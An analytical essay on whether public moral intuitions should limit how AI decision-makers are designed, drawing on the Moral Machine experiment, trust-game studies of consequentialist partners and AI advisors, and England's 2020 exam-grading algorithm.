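# Should Public Moral Intuitions Constrain How AI Decision-Makers Are Designed?

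## The dispute and the terms it turns on

Machine ethics studies how automated systems should behave when their actions help some people and harm others. Many people distrust agents, human or artificial, that decide by adding up consequences. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about whether designers should treat that distrust as a limit on what they build or as a mistake to correct.

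The question arises with self-driving cars, whose engineers must decide in advance what a car will do when its brakes fail and every available path will kill someone. Suppose they program it to minimize expected deaths. For each path, the software multiplies the number of people at risk by the probability that each will die, then chooses the path with the lowest result. If there are ten pedestrians ahead and a barrier to one side, the car will steer into the barrier and kill its passenger.

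Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, put cases like this to US residents in six online surveys. In the first, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But average agreement that the state should enforce such sacrifices stayed below the midpoint of a 100-point scale in every scenario, including the one in which the car would save ten lives. Respondents' median stated likelihood of buying a car was 59 if the government left the programming alone and 21 if it required cars to minimize casualties.

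Some of this resistance is probably self-interest, since each person is safest in a car that protects its passengers while everybody else's car minimizes deaths. Some of it may be moral, such as the belief that no government should order a car to kill its owner. The surveys do not separate these motives. The psychologist Joshua Greene, in a commentary that Scimex's *Who to kill?* summarizes, pointed out that critics will attack makers of casualty-minimizing cars for being willing to kill their own passengers, and makers of self-protective cars for devaluing everyone else.

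One camp holds that public resistance matters because it bears on legitimacy, meaning the right to decide for others. On this view, people should have a say in a rule that will govern them and that they never chose. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, set out the democratic version of the argument, in which a policy's legitimacy depends on whether the public helped shape it. An unpopular law can still be legitimate if people took part in making it, but a policy's fit with public preferences is at least some reason to adopt it.

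The other camp thinks the resistance is a mistake. Large majorities once accepted the subordination of women and the persecution of heretics, and psychologists have found that people's answers to moral dilemmas shift with their mood and the wording of the question. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, whom Savulescu and colleagues quote, concludes that "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments". On this view, a designer who gives way to the public's objection lets people die because of a prejudice.

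These positions conflict less than they seem to. A community can be wrong about a rule and still have the right to make it, just as voters have the right to choose the worse of two budgets. So there are two disagreements, one about whether the distrust is mistaken and another about how much it would matter if it were.

### Terms

An *AI decision-maker* is a system whose output wholly or largely determines what happens to people. The car is one, and so is an algorithm that ranks patients for a scarce organ, if the hospital routinely follows the ranking. A program that gives a doctor second opinions she often ignores is not one.

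*Consequentialism* is the view that the right act or rule is the one with the best results. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, judges results by total well-being. The usual example is the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. A consequentialist would divert it because one death is better than five. *Deontology* is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. Some deontologists would not divert the trolley, because they think that would be killing someone who was not in danger.

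Survey researchers often call any rule that minimizes casualties "utilitarian", which is a looser usage than philosophers'. A utilitarian might also count years of life, or the fear that a rule would cause. A count of deaths also leaves out who bears the risk. For example, a car in the middle lane between a truck and a cyclist shifts danger from one to the other by how much room it leaves each of them. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, imagine that conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists, while Program B would kill one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both would kill 20 people, so a rule that counts only deaths ranks them equally. Under B, though, nearly all the benefit goes to passengers, and cyclists die almost as often as before. A deontologist can call that a wrong done to cyclists. A consequentialist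 can object too, but only by treating an unfair spread of risk as a bad result in itself.

A *moral intuition* is a moral judgment that comes to mind without reasoning. Someone sees a picture of a child and an old man in the path of a self-driving car and feels at once that the car should spare the child. A *considered judgment* is a moral judgment that a person still holds after learning the relevant facts, reflecting on them and looking at the question impartially. The same person learns how such cars work, imagines being the old man, hears the case for ignoring age, and still thinks that the car should spare the child. A quick answer to a survey is evidence of an intuition. It may also be a considered judgment if the respondent had already thought the question through in this way, but surveys rarely record that.

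### Four meanings of "constrain"

People who want public intuitions to constrain design may mean different things by "constrain". The most demanding version is a veto on deployment. If the public rejects a car that would sacrifice its passengers, the car stays off the road, however many lives it would have saved.

A limit on permitted rules is narrower. The car may be sold, but certain ways of programming it are prohibited, and designers choose among the rest. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving set such a limit in 2017, when its Rule 9 prohibited any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age. Experts chose that limit, and the public might have chosen a different one.

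Officials can also weigh public opinion alongside safety data, law and ethical argument, and may override it. Awad and colleagues suggest, for example, that policy experts who cannot agree might use citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker.

Lastly, public opinion can be a practical obstacle with no moral authority. Buyers who dislike a rule stay away, and the designer has to plan for that. Bonnefon and colleagues treat opinion this way when they warn that a law requiring casualty-minimizing cars could cause more deaths than it prevents, because people would put off switching to a safer technology. Someone who thinks the public is simply wrong can still accept this warning.

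It matters which of these a writer means, because the same survey result can amply support one without supporting another. A finding that most people would refuse to buy a car establishes an obstacle, but establishing a veto takes a further argument.

### The Moral Machine experiment

The best-known attempt to measure the intuitions in dispute is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities opened in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment*, and their reasons belong to more than one of the senses above. They wrote that ethicists' work on self-driving cars would be useless if citizens disagreed with it and stayed away from the technology, which treats public disagreement as an obstacle. They also hoped that communities would use the occasion to decide what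 they believe to be right or wrong, which gives the public much more authority.

Each visitor saw a series of pictures of unavoidable accidents and the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The car could either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor clicked on the outcome they found preferable. A button revealed a written description.

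Each session presented 13 dilemmas, two testing each of six contrasts (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status) and one generated entirely at random. In every dilemma, the software also varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a given group, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice. The designers left out the option of stopping safely because they wanted visitors to face a choice with no satisfying answer. For simplicity, they also made every death certain and every character's identity clear, although neither would be certain in a real crash.

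More than four million people visited the site between June 2016 and December 2017, according to *Your (Future) Car’s Moral Compass*, a Behavioral Scientist article by one of the site's creators. The 2018 analysis drew on 39.61 million decisions that visitors from 233 countries and territories made in ten languages.

To compare the nine preferences, Awad and colleagues calculated how much each attribute changed a character's chance of survival, averaging over everything else in the dilemma. For age the difference was 0.49: young characters had a probability of survival 49 percentage points higher than old ones. Since every dilemma spares one group and kills the other, that works out at the younger group surviving about three times in four. From strongest to weakest, visitors preferred to spare:

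1. humans over pets
2. more lives over fewer
3. the young over the old
4. people crossing legally over jaywalkers
5. people of higher social status over people of lower status
6. the fit over the overweight
7. women over men
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. whoever would survive if the car stayed on course

Among individual characters, the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman fared best. The criminal fared worse than the dog.

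The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their profiles were across the nine preferences, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other countries of Confucian culture, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories once under French leadership. Visitors from the Eastern cluster gave less weight to youth and status. Those from the Southern cluster gave more weight to both, had a marked preference for women and for fit characters, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

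Most countries agreed on the direction of each preference but differed in its strength. Later uses of the data can obscure this agreement. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), a study of robots that run on language models, takes its benchmarks from the project's public website. The website rescales the scores so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1.

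| Preference for sparing | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The many over the few | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young over the old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher over lower status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of zero means that visitors from Japan had the weakest preference for the larger group among the 117 countries on the scale, not that they were indifferent to group size.

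Some of the national differences correlate with other facts about the countries. Visitors from more individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. Visitors from countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers, and those from countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally. Awad and colleagues see these correlations as a sign that the site measured something real, though they do not claim to know what causes them.

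Nobody drew a random sample, however. Visitors chose to come, and most of the 492,921 who filled in an optional survey about themselves were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The American respondents were younger and more often male than the American population. When the researchers reweighted them to match census figures, all the effects kept their direction and order except the small preference concerning passengers and pedestrians. Reweighting can correct for age, sex, income and education. It cannot correct for whatever else distinguishes people who seek out a website about fatal crashes, and Awad and colleagues themselves warn policymakers against taking the data as the last word. (Whether policymakers should use such data at all is a separate quarrel, in which the philosopher John Harris has called the exercise useless.)

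Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that visitors seemed to favour unequal treatment because the site gave them no way to ask for equal treatment. They put simplified versions of the dilemmas to American and British respondents and offered some of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of those without the third option saved the women, while 97.9% of those with it chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every contrast except the one between more lives and fewer.

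Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had helped the equal-treatment option, since "kill" appeared in the other two options but not in that one. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the point and run a second study with a more neutral version of that option. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status, but support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, and a narrow majority now preferred to spare the law-abiding. The reply also included unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had set a slider for each preference and could put it in the middle. They still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding. Their earlier choices had favoured executives over homeless people, but their slider answers favoured treating the two equally. This evidence is weaker than the number of users suggests,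 because each slider started at a position that the software had estimated from the user's previous choices.

The preference for saving more lives is the one preference between human lives that holds up well across all these methods. A consequentialist would predict this, and it suggests that people do not object to counting lives in itself. The preference for saving the young depends heavily on how researchers ask. The term "equal treatment" is unclear. A car that ignores everyone's age and a car that tosses a coin between one person and five both treat people equally in some sense, but the second will kill the five half the time. Paulo and Bigman have since proposed replacing the term with "impartiality".

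## What the public accepts and what is morally justified

Even if researchers settled every dispute about wording and sampling and learned exactly which rules people want self-driving cars to follow, they would still not know whether those rules are morally right.

In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2016), the philosopher Behnam Taebi distinguishes social acceptance from ethical acceptability. *Social acceptance* means that a community accepts or merely tolerates a new technology. Taebi defines *ethical acceptability* as a reflection on the moral issues the technology raises, but it is simpler to call a technology ethically acceptable if someone who weighed those issues properly would judge it permissible. A survey can establish social acceptance but not ethical acceptability, which takes a moral argument.

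Many writers do not keep to this usage. Moesker, Pesch and Doorn (2024), in *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability*, found that research on energy technologies interprets both words in diverse ways because it lacks precise definitions. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans how acceptable they found various uses of AI, and called the average answer a use's "public acceptability", though in Taebi's terms they measured acceptance.

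A community can accept something that is not morally justified. Taebi's example is a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana. The company behind it asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and some apparently did. The company had not told them that the plant would carry radiological risks, and it never gave them a numerical estimate of the danger. It also consulted communities some distance from the proposed sites but not the closest ones, where people were most at risk.

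A project can also be morally justified when the people affected do not accept it. Taebi mentions residents who opposed wind parks although the wider public endorsed wind power. If the developer of one such park told the residents everything, kept the turbines at a safe distance and shared the income with them, and they still opposed it because of a false rumour that turbines cause cancer, the park would probably be justified. The example needs these conditions because real opposition may include a fair complaint, such as that the locality bears the risk while the whole country benefits. Taebi criticizes officials and investors who treat opposition merely as an obstacle, because they ask how to win acceptance and forget to ask why people withheld it.

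His main case is a proposal for several European countries to bury their nuclear waste in one shared repository. Future generations would gain because engineers could choose from a wider range of geological sites, and having fewer repositories would reduce the risk of people breaking into one by accident after the records had been lost. But one country would have to take the others' waste, and its government and voters might agree because the country is poor and the payment is large. If agreement were the only test, rich countries would regularly send their waste to poorer ones. Taebi therefore regards the host's agreement as necessary but not sufficient. It doesn't settle whether the bargain is fair between the countries, and the people who will live near the waste in a thousand years can't take part in it.

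Better consultation does not always make a project morally justified. Moesker and Pesch (2025), in *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, studied three projects to reuse water for drinking. They concluded that even an ideal participation strategy would not have ensured ethical acceptability, because it did not critically examine the problem the technology was meant to solve. For example, a town could hold excellent hearings on how to recycle its water without discussing whether to use less.

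Public opinion is still relevant to acceptability, and Taebi gives three reasons to include it. People exposed to a risk have a right to know about it and to consent, although consent cannot mean a veto for each person, because then hardly any engineering project could go ahead. A democracy should take account of the variety of its citizens' moral views. People who live with a risk know things about it that experts do not, so even their fear or anger may point to a moral problem that experts have missed.

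Ibo van de Poel, whose account Taebi follows in part, describes more exactly how acceptance can bear on acceptability. In his account, both come from fitting judgments about cases together with general principles, a method called reflective equilibrium. With acceptance, people's judgments stay fixed and the principles have to fit them. With acceptability, people's judgments are still an input, but they are also open to criticism and can turn out to be mistaken. Suppose people judge that a self-driving car should spare five pedestrians before one, and that it should spare an executive before a homeless person. A study of acceptance would look for principles that yield both judgments. An assessment of acceptability might keep the first and discard the second because no principle that survives scrutiny supports it. Taebi keeps the two notions further apart. He places acceptance among judgments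 about particular situations and acceptability among moral theories, and hopes that they will meet in principles somewhere between.

### Legitimacy as a belief and as a right

"Legitimacy" similarly has two meanings. It can mean that people *believe* someone has the right to decide for them, or that the person *has* that right. A con man in a police uniform who pulls drivers over has legitimacy in the first sense as long as they believe he is an officer. A referee whom the whole stadium wrongly thinks corrupt has almost no legitimacy in that sense, but still has the right to award a penalty.

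When a company announces that most customers trust its lending algorithm to decide who gets a loan, it is reporting what customers believe. To show that it has the right to decide, the company would need to identify a source for that right, such as a law, a contract or a fair vote. The customers' trust may help justify the right, but it is not enough on its own if they formed it without knowing how the algorithm works.

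### What the argument from rejection needs

People who want public intuitions to limit design often argue that because most people reject a rule, designers should not build it in. As it stands, the conclusion does not follow, since a fact about what people think does not by itself establish what designers should do.

The obvious way to connect them is to add that designers should never build in a rule that most people reject. But that is false. Suppose most people in a region want its kidney-allocation software to put immigrants at the bottom of the list, and reject a rule that ignores where patients come from. Designers should build in the rule that ignores it. So anyone who argues from rejection has to explain what gives this particular rejection its force. There are at least five candidates:

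1. Rejection is evidence that the rule is wrong.
2. Rejection is evidence that an agent that follows the rule is untrustworthy.
3. A system needs the permission of the people it governs, and by rejecting the rule they withhold it.
4. Rejection shows that nobody could justify the rule to the people it affects.
5. Rejection makes the results of using the rule worse.

Public rejection of a rule can be evidence that the rule is wrong or evidence about the agent who follows it, and these depend on different facts. If it is evidence that the rule is wrong, it matters how people reached their judgment, and the views of a few hundred people who understood the rule may count for more than those of a million who did not. If it is evidence about the agent, the rule might still give the right answer in that case. A surgeon who would kill one patient to save five with his organs shows her other patients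 what kind of doctor she is, whether or not they think saving five lives justifies killing one.

Permission is different because people can refuse it without a good reason, as when a patient turns down an operation that would save her life. The collective form of permission, a community's informal and revocable approval, is called social license. Numbers matter least for justifiability. One person's serious objection may be enough to show that a rule is not justifiable to everyone, but a frivolous objection is not enough even if a majority shares it. Arguments from results depend only on how people behave, for example whether buyers put off switching to a safer car. These arguments hold even if the buyers' reasons are silly, but they lapse once buyers get used to the idea.

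A count of refusals alone is compatible with all five premises, so researchers also have to ask about reasons. Eriksson and colleagues partly did this, using a list of 100 ways of using or treating AI, of which each participant considered 12. For each one, participants ticked any of five descriptions that applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), then rated it from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable". The share of people who ticked each description predicted the average ratings very accurately.

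These descriptions bear on different premises. Safety data could confirm or refute the claim that a use of AI is risky, and if the claim holds up, it is a reason to think the use wrong. Someone who says that a use reduces accountability may mean that nobody would have to answer to the people it harms, which is closer to a complaint about justifiability. It is less clear what "unnatural" is evidence of. People may also tick a negative description because they already dislike the use, so even a very accurate prediction does not prove that they gave their actual reasons.

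### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's school exams because of the pandemic, including A levels, which students take at about 18 and universities use to choose applicants. According to the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), a transcript of MPs' questions to the exam regulator, Ofqual had advised holding the exams with students spaced apart. The Education Secretary chose calculated grades instead, and told Ofqual to keep their distribution close to that of earlier years.

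Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. Teachers submitted the grade that each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject. For each school and subject, an algorithm then predicted how many students would get each grade. It started from the school's results in previous years and adjusted them for how that year's students had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors. It then assigned the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If it predicted three As for a class of 30, the top three students got As, even if the teacher had predicted eight. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, the algorithm gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because no model could make reliable predictions for such small groups.

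Ofqual tested about a dozen algorithms on data from 2019 and chose the one that predicted grades most accurately without systematically affecting groups with protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or sex. The algorithm was designed to be accurate across the whole population while keeping national results roughly steady. There were good reasons for this. Using the teachers' grades alone would have raised the share of A levels at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%, and some schools had been more generous than others. Ofqual defended the algorithm as a consequentialist would, by the overall pattern of its results, although the algorithm was not utilitarian, since it did not add up anybody's well-being. In the tests, 51 of 55 A-level subjects had accurate predictions for more than 90% of students "within plus or minus one grade", a measure that counts a B as accurate for a student who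 deserves an A.

Ofqual had consulted the public beforehand, and 89% of respondents agreed with its aims, but only 54% agreed with giving the statistical predictions more weight than the teachers' grades. When the results came out on 13 August, the algorithm had lowered almost 40% of the teachers' assessments by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Ofqual abandoned the algorithm within days, after protests. Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

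People objected to several things, including the use of schools' past results. John Dickens of Schools Week (2021) obtained emails that include the complaint that students "will be judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit". In a written statement to MPs, Ofqual (2020) admitted that it had worried about bright students at schools with weak records. It estimated that this problem affected about 0.2% of grades, and left corrections to the appeals process because it could not tell in advance which grades to change. Ofqual also admitted that the exception for small classes had favoured private schools, though it maintained that the algorithm had still reduced their advantage overall.

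Others believed that the algorithm had penalized poorer students. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of grading across the United Kingdom, calls this belief a key cause of the public's dissatisfaction. Government figures seemed to confirm it. At grade C and above, the gap between teachers' grades and calculated grades was 10.42% for students from lower socioeconomic groups and 8.34% for those from higher ones. But research before the pandemic had suggested that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged students' grades by more. An algorithm that corrects overestimates will therefore lower those students' grades more, but it will not necessarily leave them worse off than in a normal year. The regulators' analyses found that the gaps in final grades had not widened.

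How far, then, does the protest support each of the five premises?

The protests are some evidence that the rule was wrong. People who complained about the use of schools' past results had found a real defect, but those who thought the gap between rich and poor had widened were probably mistaken. It is unclear whether the public's judgment before the results should count for more than its judgment afterwards. People who responded to the consultation were more impartial because they did not yet know who would lose, but they had agreed to aims and principles without seeing any grades. The protesters had seen the grades, and many had a university place at stake. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also had to withdraw similar models, and Ofqual concluded that a better algorithm would not have made the outcome much more acceptable. This suggests people were objecting to something more basic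 than the algorithm's design, though it does not prove they were right.

The idea that the protest revealed an untrustworthy agent has less support. MPs had asked Ofqual in early July to publish its model immediately, and their committee's chair, Robert Halfon, notes that it did not publish the details until results day. That secrecy was a reason to distrust Ofqual. But the Office for Statistics Regulation found that the teams had acted with honesty and integrity, and a student with a disappointing grade would have had the same complaint if Ofqual had published everything in May. The following January the Education Secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms", but the failure of this method had not shown that algorithms in general are untrustworthy.

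The students certainly refused permission, but it is less clear that anyone needed it. Students do not normally get to approve how examiners grade them, and the minister who chose the policy was answerable to Parliament, so he had a fair claim to decide. But Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the Education Committee that the statute that created Ofqual requires grades to be valid, maintain standards and command public confidence. This made public confidence a condition of Ofqual's legal right to carry on. A private company that designs an AI decision-maker may have no such duty.

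The protest bears most directly on justifiability, as Taylor's own example shows. In it, 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. All of them can reasonably think of themselves as A students, but in a normal year about 200 would have a bad day and get a B. To keep the number of As the same, the algorithm has to mark down 200 students. If the teachers' rankings contain no information about who would have had the bad day, about 160 of those 200 would have earned an A, and about 160 of the students who received an A would not have. That makes 320 wrong grades, compared with 200 if everybody got an A. Real rankings contain some information, so fewer than 320 grades would be wrong in practice. Still, a student who was marked down without having had the chance to sit the exam could ask why the algorithm had picked her, and the answer would be mostly about how many As the country ought to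 have.

Other people had reason to object to the alternative, but they were not the ones protesting. Students whose teachers graded strictly would lose out to students whose teachers graded generously, and applicants from the years before and after would have to compete against inflated grades. The protest shows that some students had a serious objection to the algorithm, but whether the algorithm was unjustifiable depends on how that objection compares with the objections to the alternative.

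The protest clearly supports the premise about results. Ofqual acknowledged that its approach had distressed students, disrupted university admissions and shaken confidence in the qualifications. Those harms were real whether or not the grades were fair. But the Office for Statistics Regulation feared that giving way would lead public bodies to avoid useful models in case of a backlash. Taylor told MPs that the fundamental mistake had been to believe that the public would ever accept the system, but in the same session he still defended it as the fairer option.

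## Whether distrust of consequentialist agents is a sound inference

People who object to a consequentialist rule are sometimes objecting to anyone who would follow it. Patients would avoid the surgeon who kills one to save five, even if they couldn't say what was wrong with his reasoning. The case for calling that reaction rational has three premises:

1. A person's moral judgments are evidence of how that person will treat a partner.
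2. People who would sacrifice one person to save several are, on average, less committed to their partners than people who would refuse.
3. If a trait is more common among untrustworthy people than among trustworthy ones, it is rational to trust someone less on learning that they have it.

It follows that people are right to place less trust in anyone who endorses sacrificing one person to save several. Hardly anyone would dispute the point about probability, and it is plausible that moral judgments are some guide to conduct. The dispute is mostly over whether people who would make that sacrifice really are less committed to their partners.

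*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) gives two reasons to expect people to distrust consequentialists. Someone who thinks that promises bind whatever the consequences seems safer to lend money to than someone who will reconsider when the debt falls due. And people who refuse to harm one person to save several may feel a strong aversion to hurting anyone, which is reassuring in a partner. (The same reasons may help explain why moral intuitions lean towards deontology, if people with such intuitions attracted more partners.) In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a discussion with Crockett, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the worry from the consequentialist's side: "under some circumstances, I might decide to break the rule".

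### The trust experiments

Everett and his co-authors measured trust partly with a game. One player receives a small sum and decides how much of it to send to a partner. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. The first player profits only if the partner returns more than was sent, so the amount sent measures trust.

Before playing, participants learned how their partner had answered the footbridge dilemma, a variant of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Some partners had said that it was right to push him because five lives are worth more than one, and others had said that killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. Psychologists usually call the first group consequentialists and the second deontologists, although one answer is weak evidence that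 someone holds either moral theory.

Playing for real money, 144 Americans sent 59% of their stake to a partner who had refused to push, compared with 40% to one who would push, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.46). The gap was larger in ratings than in behaviour. In a separate study of 195 people, rated trustworthiness differed by more than a full standard deviation (*d* = 1.07).

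The researchers then changed the dilemma to find out what people were reacting to. In one version, a switch opens a trapdoor under the stranger, so nobody has to push him. Another was the original trolley problem, in which the one worker's death is a side effect of diverting the trolley, not the means of stopping it. In a third, a soldier caught in a trap begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death, and the commander can spare him that only by killing him.

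| Dilemma | Participants | Share of stake sent to a partner who rejected the killing | Share sent to a partner who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Original trolley problem | 122 | 53% | 59% (difference not significant) |
| Trapped soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

The studies differed in design, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but a larger experiment with 740 people compared the footbridge and original trolley problems directly. Participants rated the deontologist as far more trustworthy than the consequentialist in the footbridge case (*d* = 0.89) but rated the two about equally in the trolley case (*d* = 0.05). When choosing a partner, 70% chose the deontologist in the footbridge case and 64% chose the consequentialist in the trolley case.

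People distrust those who would use somebody's body as a tool for saving others, not everyone who decides by the number of lives saved. In the soldier's case, participants sent more money to the partner who would kill, although they rated the one who refused as more moral. Everett and colleagues take this to mean that people prefer partners who respect others' wishes to partners who follow rules rigidly.

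Everett and colleagues rejected another explanation, that people trust whoever agrees with them. Most participants would not push the stranger, so this could explain why most would prefer a partner who gave the same answer. But the minority who would push generally showed no preference for partners who agreed with them.

Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, found that participants strongly preferred partners who agreed with them about a moral dilemma. They told each participant how eight supposed partners had answered versions of a dilemma in which a doctor can vent gas from a room full of patients into a room with one soldier. Among the 930 people analyzed, those who favoured venting the gas gave utilitarian partners about 2.7 more credits out of ten than they gave deontological ones, while those who opposed it gave utilitarian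 partners about 1.5 fewer. Most participants favoured venting, so utilitarians received more overall. Whether the soldier's exposure was a means or a side effect made no detectable difference to trust, which counts against the idea that people mainly react to someone being used as a tool. The experiment had only one basic scenario. The researchers also excluded a third of their sample, mostly for failing a comprehension question that they later thought confusing, but the results were nearly the same with those people included.

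Myers and Everett (2025) extended this work to machines in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. In their first study, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read about advisors who recommended for or against sacrificing one person to save others. Half the participants were told the advisors were human experts, and half were told they were AI systems. In some dilemmas the victim's death was the means of saving the others, as when someone must smother a crying baby so that soldiers will not find the people hiding with it. In others it was a side effect, as when a submarine's crew can redirect oxygen from one unconscious person to a larger group.

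Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, even when both gave the same advice. They trusted utilitarian advisors less than non-utilitarian ones when the death was a means, and more when it was a side effect. Whether participants agreed with the advice explained most of this difference. In the dilemmas where the death was a means, the standardized coefficient was 0.58 for agreement and 0.09 for the remaining advantage of non-utilitarian advisors.

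A second study of 1,030 people compared advice to harm someone with advice to help strangers impartially. In an example of the second kind, a father could give his savings to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for his son's classmate. Participants trusted utilitarian advisors less in both kinds of case. After the researchers controlled for participants' agreement with the advice, the distrust disappeared for advice to help strangers but remained for advice to harm someone, though it was small (0.11). It was also weaker for AI advisors than for human ones, although the first study had found no such difference.

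People also expected machines to be utilitarian. When 377 participants compared four advisors without knowing which were human, 48.5% picked the one who always endorsed sacrificing one person to save more as the most likely to be an AI. They most trusted the advisor who always rejected the sacrifice. They trusted that advisor even more than one who rejected killing one person to save five but endorsed it to save about a thousand, so predictability probably accounts for some of the trust. All these people were rating imaginary advisors, and none had to act on the advice.

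### How much trust should a consequentialist answer cost?

The experiments show that, at least in some cases, people trust someone less for endorsing the sacrifice. They are right to do so if trustworthy people endorse it less often than untrustworthy people do.

Suppose that 80% of potential partners are trustworthy. Suppose also that 30% of trustworthy people would push the stranger off the footbridge, and 60% of untrustworthy people would. Out of every 100 people, 80 are trustworthy and 24 of them would push. The other 20 are untrustworthy and 12 of them would push. That makes 36 people who would push, of whom 24 are trustworthy. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

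P(trustworthy | would push) = (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67

Learning that a partner would push should therefore lower the probability that he is trustworthy from 0.80 to 0.67. The probability should rise to about 0.88 if we learn that he would refuse, since 56 of the 64 people who would refuse are trustworthy.

A fall of 13 points can be enough to change a decision. Suppose that in a trust game the experimenter triples whatever a player sends, a trustworthy partner returns half of what he receives, and an untrustworthy one returns nothing. A player who sends 20 cents to a partner she knows nothing about can expect 24 cents back. If she knows that he would push the stranger, she can expect only 20 cents back, so she can expect no gain from sending the money.

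The size of the fall depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so 5% and 10% would have the same effect as 30% and 60%.

| Trustworthy people who would push | Untrustworthy people who would push | Ratio | Probability that someone who would push is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 60% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 90% | 3 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.89 |

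If the likelihood ratio is 1, the answer is no evidence of whether the agent is trustworthy, and a person who lowers her trust is making a mistake. If it is below 1, she should trust the consequentialist more. Siegel and colleagues (2018) concluded that people form moral impressions by an asymmetric kind of Bayesian updating. But someone can update in the right way and still be wrong about the ratio.

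### Are deontologists more trustworthy?

Kahneman asked Crockett whether people are wired to like deontologists or to like trustworthy people. The distinction would matter little if deontologists did behave better, and researchers can test whether they do by having the same people answer a moral dilemma and then play a game for money.

Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial…*, tested whether people who give consequentialist answers are less trustworthy. In the first of two games, 72 Americans answered the trapdoor dilemma and then decided how much of 60 cents to return to a player who had trusted them. The 38 who had refused to open the trapdoor returned 33.2% on average, and the 34 who would open it returned 34.4%. Other participants, who learned a player's answer before deciding whether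 to trust them, were more willing to trust those who had refused.

In the second game, people who had answered the dilemma could give part of 20 cents to a stranger who could not repay them. The 77 deontologists gave 22% and the 69 consequentialists gave 24%. Observers had predicted 30% from the deontologists and 24% from the consequentialists. Starting from even odds, the researchers calculated a probability of about 92% that the two groups were equally trustworthy and 91% that they were equally generous.

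The result is less certain than those probabilities suggest. The statistics for the first game imply a standard error of about six percentage points, so deontologists could return ten points more or less than consequentialists without the experiment detecting it. The paper's significance test for the observers' predictions in the second game also repeats the figures from the first, apparently by mistake. This weakens the evidence that people expected deontologists to be more generous, but it does not affect the comparison of what the two groups gave.

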